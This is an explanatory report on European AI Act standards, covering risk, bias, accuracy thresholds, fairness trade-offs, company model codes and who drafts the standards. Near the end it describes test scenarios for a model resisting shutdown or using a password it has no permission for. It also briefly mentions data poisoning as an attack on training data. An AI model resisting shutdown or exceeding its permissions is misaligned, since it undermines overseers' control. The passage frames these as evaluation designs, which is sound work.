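The risk management draft, prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes risks faced by organisations. CEN-CENELEC's definition of harm includes interference with a fundamental right even when the person suffers no loss or does not notice, so covert surveillance can count as harm even if the person watched never finds out.

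The provider begins with the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It identifies hazards (potential sources of harm) and works out how people could be exposed to them. In a CV-sorting tool, the hazard might be a model that has learned to mark down applicants for career breaks. The hazardous situation arises when an employer uses the tool on applications from parents returning to work, and the harm is discrimination against them.

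The provider then estimates the probability and severity of the harm and compares the risk with its acceptability criteria. If the risk is too high, the provider applies control measures in the standard's order of priority, checks that they work and evaluates the remaining, or residual, risk. It must also judge all the residual risks together, since several small ones may add up to a large one. The provider records the results in a risk management file and revisits the analysis when new information arrives after sale.

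The draft has a separate clause on testing, including tests under real-world conditions. These tests take place in the setting where people will use the system and may require participants' informed consent.

A provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". A private company must therefore judge what society accepts, and one that wants to sell a borderline product has an obvious interest in concluding that society accepts the risk. Two annexes give guidance on fundamental rights and on the evidence behind the criteria, but both are informative, meaning that they contain no requirements.

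### Data, bias and security

The data duties in Article 10 range from design choices and data collection to examining data for bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The draft standard on datasets, prEN 18284, defines metrics and a methodology for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. The provider of the nurse-recruitment tool would have to check whether the CVs in its dataset resemble those of future applicants (representativeness) and whether qualifications are recorded accurately (correctness).

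A large archive of old applications is cheap and may contain few errors, but it can still misrepresent today's applicants if the hospitals used to recruit mostly from one country. The datasets draft refers normatively to the bias draft, prEN 18283, for the parts of Article 10 on finding and correcting biases. A provider will therefore need both documents, and will also need to decide which measure of fairness suits the system.

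The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, supports the part of Article 15 that deals with attacks. Some of these attacks are specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. An ordinary security check of the company's servers could miss this because the software would still run normally.

ETSI's AI cybersecurity standard, EN 304 223, sets out 13 principles for securing AI models and systems across five phases, from design to end of life. It covers AI beyond the AI Act's high-risk category, and much of its advice could help a provider prepare for Article 15. But the Commission addressed its AI Act standards request to CEN and CENELEC, and EN 304 223 was not written in response to it. Following the standard therefore creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15, even though it is a European standard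 from a recognised European standards organisation.

### Procedures, test methods and results

A standard can specify how an organisation should work, how to carry out a test, or what result a product must achieve. EN 18286 mostly specifies how an organisation should work. An assessor can check that a provider has a test plan, that competent people carried it out and that someone acted on the results. These checks help show whether the provider would notice a fault, but a well-run provider can still choose a poor test.

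Standards such as prEN 18281, on computer vision, are meant to provide common ways of evaluating a system's accuracy, so that results can be compared. A test method alone does not determine whether a result is good enough.

The toy standard EN 71-1 sets both a method, the pull test on the rabbit's eye, and a required result, that no loose piece fits in the cylinder. The published AI drafts also contain some requirements for the product. The logging draft, for instance, requires an AI system to be technically able to record events automatically, and an assessor can check whether it is. But it is harder to judge whether the records are detailed enough, just as it is harder to establish that a system is accurate enough than that its provider tested its accuracy.

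EN 18286 includes exact reporting deadlines of two, ten and 15 days for providers, but these do not limit how many mistakes the system may make.

### Who sets the pass mark

Clause 5.2.2 of the logging draft in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires the provider to decide what level of traceability suits the system's intended purpose. Traceability here means that an authority or the provider can use the logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning and check that it was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Two providers of similar tools could reasonably choose different levels of detail.

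The clause limits this freedom. The provider must examine the hazardous situations it has identified, and some findings trigger additional requirements. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. A hospital can correct a bad hire sooner than a patient can recover from a missed diagnosis, so a hiring system and a diagnostic system may need different retention periods. CEN ties the requirement to the consequences of failure without setting one retention period for every system.

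Accuracy falls under clause 8.4.1 of the EN 18286 enquiry draft, which covers testing and refers readers to the planned accuracy standard for more information. The provider must write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The tests must be reproducible and suit both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. CEN-CENELEC gives no figure and the provider sets the limit, so a company that accepts 90% accuracy and one that requires 97% can both satisfy this clause.

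The right measure of a tool's performance depends on the task and on which mistakes do more harm, so there is good reason not to write a single accuracy threshold into a standard for every sector. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants for a job are qualified. A tool that rejects everyone is right about the other 950 and so is 95% accurate, although it is useless to the employer and unfair to the 50. A threshold of 95% would pass this tool but fail one that found every qualified applicant and wrongly recommended 60 others, because its accuracy would be 94%.

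Fixed figures can also become outdated, or encourage companies to train a system for the test. A threshold that is hard to meet one year may be trivial a few years later, but changing a European standard takes time. Until the standard is changed, a provider could cite meeting the old figure as proof that it had done enough.

When the provider sets the figure, the company that would lose money from a failed test also decides what counts as failure. The documentation rules let an assessor see the choice and challenge a weak justification, but without an external benchmark the challenge may come down to one expert's opinion against another's. Buyers also cannot easily compare products, and a careful provider may lose business to a competitor that sets itself an easier target.

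JTC 21 could take a middle course between setting one universal threshold and setting none. It could prescribe a common test and reporting method, then add minimum results for narrow tasks on which experts agree, such as recognising one type of object under stated conditions. Existing logging requirements that become stricter as the possible harm grows are similar. The common method would have to come first, because a 95% threshold means little if each provider chooses its own test data.

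This would also fit the Joint Research Centre's criteria for AI Act standards. In 2024 the centre called for standards that address risks to people and focus on AI systems and products. It also wanted them to be clear, sufficiently prescriptive, usable across sectors, up to date with the state of the art and consistent with one another. The aims of being prescriptive and being usable across sectors conflict, because a requirement that works for both a CV-sorting tool and a fall detector can rarely prescribe a precise result for either.

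The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a more flexible approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023. The framework groups its advice under four functions: "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (a system's context and possible effects), "measure" (assessing risks) and "manage" (responding to them). It overlaps considerably with EN 18286 and prEN 18228, but does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may tolerate.

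NIST and JTC 21 both largely let the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can adopt only the parts of the NIST framework it finds useful. An EU provider may also choose not to use a harmonised standard, but it must still satisfy the AI Act, and an authority can reject the provider's reasoning if its risk limit doesn't protect people adequately.

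## How ethical principles become requirements that can be checked

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, among them fairness, transparency and accountability. To test a requirement like fairness, someone has to decide what it means for a particular system, what evidence would show it, and how much is enough. Some of these decisions are technical, but others determine whose interests count for more when they conflict.

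### The guidelines of 2019 and the checklist of 2020

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group published draft guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust.

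The group then turned its seven requirements into questions that developers and users of AI could answer about their own systems. More than 350 stakeholders helped test the first version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page, and the final list appeared in July 2020.

Some of the questions in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) can be answered by testing the system. One is whether it has a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Many others are about whether the organisation has "put in place" measures or processes, and a truthful yes to these doesn't show how much work the organisation put into them.

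The list has no pass mark, and organisations may leave out questions or add their own. The High-Level Expert Group on AI declined to guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. The list can help a team notice problems it has overlooked, but a completed copy gives outsiders only weak evidence that the system meets the requirements.

### Which requirements became law

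A recital of the AI Act describes the expert group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. Legislators still turned large parts of them into duties, mostly for high-risk systems, whereas the group had written them for all kinds of AI.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main legal duties | What remained largely voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 on oversight; a ban on certain harmful manipulation | Limiting emotional attachment and addiction |
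| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 on data; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on personal data | Little |
| Transparency | Articles 12, 13 and 50; a right to an explanation of some decisions | Checking whether users understand the system's decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 on bias; accessibility rules | Consulting affected groups; choosing a definition of fairness with them |
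| Societal and environmental well-being | Employers must inform workers before using high-risk AI at work | Reducing energy use; preventing the loss of skills |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 17; complaints to authorities; fines | Ethics review boards |

Robustness and safety carried over into the Act almost in full, probably because EU product law already had ways of dealing with faults and accidents. Environmental well-being carried over least. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct on this but does not require the provider of a high-risk system to limit the system's energy use.

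The Act makes only part of the fairness principle a legal requirement. A provider must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them, but the Act does not specify how to measure whether a system treats two groups fairly.

### From values to a design: IEEE 7000

Sebastian Hallensleben, an AI expert at the German technology association VDE, has described three ways of handling ethics in a standard. The drafters can write explicit moral rules, for instance that a child's life matters more than an old person's. They can set a uniform way to describe systems, so that a product might be rated A for privacy and D for transparency. Or they can prescribe only how an organisation makes its ethical decisions.

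IEEE 7000 prescribes a decision process. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes standards, approved it in June 2021, and ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), gives a care robot for a nursing home as an example of a suitable project. A team designing such a robot would go through five processes:

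1. The team describes how the robot will be used and whom it will affect, including people who never operate it, such as visitors. It notes the first values at stake and examines whether the project is feasible.
2. Stakeholders name the benefits and harms they expect. To draw these out, the team uses utilitarianism, which looks at consequences, virtue ethics, which looks at character, and duty ethics, along with other theories suited to the local culture. A resident might say that she does not want anyone to see her undressed, which the team would record under privacy. Senior managers rank the values, and the team checks them against the law and international ethical guidelines.
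3. The team turns the values into "ethical value requirements" and then into requirements for the system. "Residents can wash unobserved" might become "the camera switches off before the robot enters a bathroom".
4. The designers choose features and controls that reduce the risks to each value. A control can be technical, such as a lens cover, or organisational, such as a rule for the staff. The team then validates that the design incorporates the values.
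5. Throughout the project, the team shares information with stakeholders and keeps records, so that an auditor can trace a design feature back to the value behind it.

After the third process, a tester can send the robot into the bathroom twenty times, by different routes and in different light, and check whether the camera ever records.

But the result depends on the people who carry out the process. Managers who care little about privacy can rank it low, and the check against the law will change that only if the ranking leads to something unlawful. ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that following their standard cannot guarantee an ethical system. The standard does not prescribe what is ethical, and it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy.

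The method works best when designers know where people will use the product. ISO/IEC/IEEE consider it less suitable for a generic camera system or a computer chip with many uses. A general-purpose AI model presents the same difficulty because its developer cannot interview everyone it may affect.

### From values to a grade: VDE SPEC 90012

VDE's specification, VDE SPEC 90012, describes AI products in a uniform way by grading them from A to G on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Hallensleben told the association's magazine that the energy labels on household appliances were the model (VDE, 2022).

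*From Principles to Practice* (AI Ethics Impact Group, 2020) sets out the scheme behind the grades, which has four levels. A value is a general concern, such as privacy. Criteria define what fulfils or violates the value. People usually can't observe directly whether a criterion is met, so each criterion has indicators, which are questions. The possible answers are called observables, and each has a grade.

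Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, divide privacy into three criteria: how the organisation processes data, how it protects personal data in the AI system, and how it informs people and obtains their consent. One indicator for the protection of personal data is the degree of anonymity of the data used. Its observables are:

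- **A:** the developer can justify the claim that the dataset contains no personal data.
- **B:** the developer has removed everything that directly identifies a person and anonymised the rest.
- **C:** the developer has anonymised the data with state-of-the-art methods.
- **D:** the developer has pseudonymised the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- **G:** the developer has taken no measures.

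To combine the answers, an assessor converts the grades into scores from 0 for A to 6 for G. The rounded average of the indicators gives the grade for a criterion, and the rounded average of the criteria gives the grade for the value. A hypothetical CV-sorting tool might do as follows:

| Criterion | Indicator | Finding | Grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Compliance with the GDPR | Yes | A (0) |
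| Protection of personal data | Anonymity of the data | Codes replace names | D (3) |
| Protection of personal data | Extraction of personal data from the AI system | No measures | G (6) |
| Protection of personal data | Defence against attacks | Risk analysis, countermeasures, strict access control and penetration tests | A (0) |
| Consent and information | All indicators together | Information in general terms | C (2) |

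The three scores for protecting personal data average 3, so the tool gets a D for that criterion. The three criteria average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the tool gets a C for privacy. A buyer who sees only the C would not know that the developer had done nothing to stop the model from revealing the personal data in its training set.

As a partial safeguard, Hauschke and Hildebrandt designate some indicators as "negative anchors", and a G on any of these lowers the whole criterion to G. But there are no anchors at the next level up, where the criteria are averaged. A company that violated the GDPR would get a G for data processing, but if its product got an A for the other two criteria, it would still average a C for privacy. The label would not make the violation obvious.

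The grades also depend on effort more often than on results. For an A in defence against attacks, the developer must have conducted penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the system, but the grade's description does not mention how the tests turned out.

The specification sets no minimum grades. A hospital or a government could write a tender that requires at least a B for privacy, which would be harder with the expert group's open questions. Suppliers would then have to prove the same set of answers, and the buyer could compare them. VDE still uses the specification, but it is not a harmonised standard, so even an A in every category gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

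People have to make a new value judgement at each step from value to observable, and the AI Ethics Impact Group did not present these steps as deductions. Much can depend on a single judgement, as in the case of fairness.

### One hiring system, three measures of fairness

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 60 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. A hiring system selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones from each group.

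| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 7 |
| Total selected | 52 | 31 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 92% | 77% |
| Share of those rejected who are qualified | 25% | 9% |

The system has equal error rates, so qualified applicants have the same chance of being selected in either group, as do unqualified applicants. Many people would call this fair. But the selection rates are unequal, at 52% and 31%, and so is the precision, the share of selected applicants who are qualified. An employer who hires from both lists will more often find that someone from group B is unqualified, and may begin to distrust the whole group.

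The developer can equalise one of these figures only by making another less equal. To select 52 people from group B, the system would have to accept at least 22 unqualified applicants, which would lower precision there to 58% at best. The system could raise precision in group B to 92% by keeping the 24 qualified people and accepting only two unqualified ones. But an unqualified applicant from group A would then have a 10% chance of selection, compared with about 3% for one from group B.

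### The impossibility result

The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *a* the share of qualified applicants the system selects, and *b* the share of unqualified applicants it selects. The selection rate is then

*b* + *p*(*a* − *b*).

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the selection rates can be equal only if *a* equals *b*. In that case, being qualified makes no difference to an applicant's chances.

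For precision it is easier to use odds, the number of qualified people selected for each unqualified one:

(*a* / *b*) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In the example, *a*/*b* is 8 in both groups. Group A has 1.5 qualified applicants for each unqualified one, and multiplying by 8 gives odds of 12 to 1, or 48 to 4. Group B has about 0.43, which gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, or 24 to 7. Precision has to differ because the groups have the same *a*/*b* but different ratios of qualified to unqualified applicants.

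If two groups have different shares of qualified people, a system that selects some qualified and some unqualified applicants generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across the groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this result in 2016. In the same year, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for systems that give each person a score. If a score means the same probability of being qualified in both groups, the average score of qualified people and the average score of unqualified people cannot both be equal across the groups, unless the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the system predicts perfectly.

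A more accurate system would narrow the gap in precision but not the gap in selection rates. If the system selected just 1% of unqualified applicants, precision would rise to 99% in group A and 97% in group B, a difference few employers would notice. The selection rates would still be about 48% and 25%. A perfect system would select 60 people from group A and 30 from group B, an even wider gap.

### Why the choice is not technical

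The mathematics shows which measures conflict but not which one to prefer. A qualified applicant from group B has most to gain from equal treatment of qualified people. Someone concerned about the group's long exclusion from a profession may care more about selection rates, and an employer may care more about precision.

The choice also depends on how "qualified" is measured in the data. If it means that an applicant passed a relevant skills test, the difference between 60 and 30 may be real, though it may still reflect unequal schooling. If it means that past managers gave similar people good reviews, some of the difference may come from the managers' prejudice. A system with equal error rates would then reproduce that prejudice, because the error rates are calculated as if the managers' reviews were correct.

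EU equality law limits the choice of measure but does not prescribe one. A neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage can be indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it, so the employer might have to defend the gap between 52% and 31% in court. Forcing the rates to be equal is also legally risky. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men in areas where women were under-represented.

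*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reports a similar hiring example from James Davenport, a British expert in JTC 21. He pointed out that no EU or UK law specifies whether a shortlist should have equal numbers of each gender, match the proportions among the applicants, or follow some other pattern. But a program has to follow some rule, and Davenport thought it unreasonable for policymakers to ask standards bodies for a rule that the policymakers had not set themselves.

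### Should technical committees decide?

Under the EU's approach to product law, legislators are meant to make the political choices themselves. Galvagna notes that the law on boats, for example, sets maximum noise levels in decibels. The AI Act sets no comparable numerical limits on error or unfairness.

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making under the proposed EU AI Act. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung have since criticised the final Act for relying on product safety methods to protect these rights. Protecting a right often requires weighing it against another, which courts and parliaments normally do.

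Many of the committee's experts seem to agree. David Filip told Galvagna that a technical committee could work out how to reduce worker deaths from machinery, but not how much intrusion into privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury. Ansgar Koene, another committee expert, said his colleagues "dance around" the meaning of terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define social norms. They preferred to write standards on procedures and documentation.

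Galvagna interviewed only a few people, while the Act was still a proposal. But the drafts published since then mostly fit the interviewees' account, because JTC 21 usually lets the provider set the limits. The objection that technical experts impose their values on everyone else may therefore be wrong, but they have left the decision to companies, which have even less claim to make it for the public. Galvagna called this a regulatory gap and suggested that the Commission fill it with common specifications, or that a proposed benchmarking institute take up the questions the committee avoids. She also wanted civil society to participate more, although she doubted that this alone would settle the legal questions.

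Defenders of procedural standards can reply that a committee can be useful by prescribing how a provider chooses and justifies a definition of fairness, even if the committee doesn't choose one itself. In VDE SPEC 90012, a provider that only supplies a definition of fairness gets an E on that indicator. To get an A, it must develop the definition with the people affected, including marginalised groups, apply it throughout the system's life and publish its reasons. Other indicators cover the measures of fairness the provider tracks and the trade-offs it has made between fairness and aims such as performance or privacy.

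The reply is convincing about the committee's role. A standard could require the hiring system's provider to report selection rates, error rates and precision for each group, state which of these it chose to equalise, and explain who is worse off as a result. Engineers are competent to specify such a report, and an assessor would see the figures of 52% and 31% in it. The requirement would fit naturally in the bias draft, prEN 18283.

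But a provider can document its choice well and still choose badly. It could consult group B, record the group's objections and then keep the measure that its paying customers prefer. The procedure protects applicants only if an authority or a court is willing to overrule such a choice. Either would have stronger grounds to do so if legislators or equality authorities made at least some of these choices themselves, sector by sector, starting with uses such as hiring where discrimination law is already well developed.

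### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Filling in the table for the hiring system requires knowing which applicants belong to which group. An applicant's sex is ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation fall into the "special categories" of data that the GDPR generally forbids processing without a specific exception. Privacy law could therefore prevent a company from checking for discrimination.

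The original AI Act contained an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that uses a CV-sorting tool can now rely on it as well as the company that built the tool. Processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and six conditions apply:

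- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict the re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation protect it.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
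- The company records why it needed the data and why other data was not enough.

The legislators justified the wider exception by pointing out that bias can also arise from a deployer's actions or in tools outside the high-risk category. They made the article apply before the high-risk duties begin so that providers can look for bias while they prepare.

The safeguards make testing harder. The ban on sharing makes it difficult to give the data to an independent laboratory, at least if Article 4a is the only legal basis. Once the data is deleted, a second team will find it difficult to repeat the original test. A provider may therefore have to keep aggregated results and a precise description of its method, and an assessor would have to rely on these or collect new data.

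Article 4a is also mainly a permission. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but the legislators expressly stated that the exception creates no such obligation for those it newly covers. A company in this second group can still choose not to collect the data that would show how its tool treats ethnic minorities, unless another law requires it to find out.

### Codes that companies write for their own models

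Developers of general-purpose models also write codes that describe how they want their models to behave. One company decides on the text of each code and can change it, so these codes are not standards in the sense used by CEN or ISO.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its code, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. A tester could easily check a rule about the format of an answer, but "care", like "fairness", must be turned into specific requirements before anyone can fail a model for lacking it. Evaluators can test other parts of the Model Spec more easily, by giving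 a model a clear instruction within OpenAI's firm boundaries and seeing whether it complies, or by asking it about facts it demonstrably knows and seeing whether it answers honestly.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, also contains requirements that evaluators can turn directly into test scenarios. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An evaluator could order a shutdown halfway through a job, or set a task that a model can finish only by using a password it has no permission to use. Both tests have a clear pass criterion, but a model that passes a few such tests may behave differently when the temptation is less obvious. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised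 version to guide development from 2027, so tests run before then would show how far its models were from meeting the code.

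## Who takes part in writing the standards, and who can see the work

The experts who draft the AI Act standards in JTC 21 come from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of them, and two counts made in 2025 differ on whether business has a majority. The dispute reached the European Ombudsman, who closed her inquiry in November 2026 and asked the Commission to press for more openness.

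### How an expert joins and who votes

Most experts enter JTC 21 through a national standards body. A data scientist in Lyon who wanted to work on the bias draft would pay the membership fee of AFNOR, the French body, and join its "mirror committee", the national group that follows JTC 21. She could then ask AFNOR to send her to a JTC 21 working group, where she would speak for herself and her employer, not for France, and try to agree on a text with the other experts.

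National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts. Each country's mirror committee agrees on a position, and the head of the delegation has to present it even if she disagrees with it. The French vote on a draft therefore depends on who takes part in AFNOR's committee.

These votes can stop a draft. The enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft failed on both criteria (the number of countries in favour and their share of the population). The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, adds that the enquiry drew 1,288 comments. JTC 21 set aside five days in London in March for experts who disputed the editor's answers to the comments. CEN and CENELEC approved the revised standard in July.

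Only countries vote, but a company with branches in six countries can join six national bodies, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present their committees' positions, but a head of delegation usually has time to attend every meeting and can influence those positions.

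Industry also made up more than half of the three mirror committees whose membership lists Corporate Europe Observatory analysed. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members came from industry. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one, which takes part in European standards work despite Brexit. Many listed members do little. An officer in one national committee said that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote any of it.

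### The organisations for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses

The EU's standardisation regulation, Regulation 1025/2012, gives consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses a right to representation. Each has its own EU-funded organisation to represent it. Officials call these "Annex III organisations", after Annex III of that regulation. Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, is unrelated.

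They can attend meetings, send experts to working groups, propose wording and lead groups. They cannot vote. The European Commission described their roles and funding to the Ombudsman in February 2026:

| Organisation | Interest | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
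| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environment | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year, but they fund standards work of every kind, and the Commission did not say how much goes to AI. Its 2025 evaluation of the regulation found that EU funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory considers the funding often insufficient. Both can be true, because a grant may cover one full-time expert while a large company can send five.

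Other groups take part without this special status, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they make a difference in the working groups, where an argument can change a draft before anyone votes. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw more participation than usual but wanted to see the votes before deciding whether it had any effect.

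Besides lacking a vote, the four organisations have no automatic right to join the international AI committee run by ISO and IEC. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC standards, according to a progress chart the committee published in 2024. Corporate representatives had edited six of the seven ISO/IEC texts for which the chart listed an editor. A consumer expert who first sees such a text in JTC 21 has to argue for changes to a document that others have already negotiated.

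The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that large companies do not always win. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that big US technology companies had pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The argument still delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected, without offering proof, that the companies wanted the delay. Small businesses had the most to lose from the delay because they are the least able to prepare for the AI Act without a standard.

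### Two counts of the membership

Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, including on LinkedIn, for people who said they were involved in JTC 21. The committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent its members and observers a questionnaire in March 2025.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | JTC 21 questionnaire, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 143 found online | 146 who replied, out of 195 eligible |
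| Business | 54 from companies (38%) and 24 from consultancies (17%) | Less than half |
| Others | 23 from academia and think tanks (16%), 13 from civil society (9%) | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents: more than half |

The two results are closer than they look. The biggest difference may be the category of "independents", which has no counterpart in the four groups Corporate Europe Observatory reported. A self-employed consultant might count as a consultancy in one survey and call herself independent in the other. If the 29 people outside the four groups all work outside business, moving seven of the 24 consultants into the independent category would reduce business from a majority to a minority, with 71 of the 143 people.

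Either method could also have missed certain people. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, while civil servants may never mention it, so an online search could overstate the share of consultants. The questionnaire came from a task group led by a trade union body, and experts who care about inclusiveness may have been more willing to answer it. ETUC acknowledges that the replies may not be representative. A bare majority of the 146 respondents is 74 people, or 38% of those eligible, so the 49 who did not reply could have reversed a narrow result.

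The European Commission has taken both sides on whether industry participants are in the majority. In January 2025, before the questionnaire, it accepted in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It put the number of registered experts at more than 200. Thirteen months later, it cited the questionnaire to the Ombudsman as evidence that the other groups were in the majority.

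Neither count supports the stronger claim that a few technology giants make up most of the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found 54 corporate representatives, of whom nearly a quarter came from US companies and four from Huawei. Together, these two groups made up about 12% of the people identified, although some consultants may also have been working for these companies. The evidence that Big Tech dominates comes from interviews, several of them anonymous, about who attends, who drafts and who coordinates across delegations. A headcount can't confirm or refute what the interviewees described.

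CEN-CENELEC keeps its membership list on an internal platform, where each expert's entry shows only the national body that appointed them. A list that also gave each expert's employer, clients and the drafts they worked on would make it much clearer who takes part in writing the standards.

### What the courts have decided

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice are central to the argument about access. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over defective stone. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone because such standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

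The case concerned a finished standard and a commercial contract, so the Court had no reason to decide who may sit on a drafting committee, or whether the public may see the committee's drafts, minutes and members' names.

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled against the Commission. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards form part of EU law and people should be able to read the law. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so the same reasoning should apply to its text.

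This second judgment did not settle the question of access to the drafting documents. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

The European Commission treats the silence as a reason to keep drafts and minutes secret. It argues that a standard has no legal effect, and so is not part of EU law, until it is cited. It concludes that there "cannot be an overriding public interest" in seeing them, and that it must refuse access because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

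The Commission is right that drafts have no legal effect, but its conclusion goes further than the judgment. The Court found that legal effect was a sufficient reason for disclosure, but did not hold that it was the only one. Someone could argue that the public has a strong interest in knowing who proposed a rule on discrimination while the rule can still be changed. The law will remain unsettled until a court decides the question.

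### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory first asked the Commission, in May 2025, for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing whom the experts worked for. But five officials in its AI Office can log in to the JTC 21 folders on CEN-CENELEC's platform.

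By then the group had already complained to the Ombudsman, on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. The group made four demands:

- Publish the affiliations of the experts.
- Make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- Publish the minutes and working documents.
- Improve the balance between business and other interests.

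The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and put 13 questions to the European Commission. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this difficult to reconcile with the duty of oversight in *James Elliott Construction*. She also noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

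In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that duty but rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude every expert from a company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose much of the knowledge it needs.

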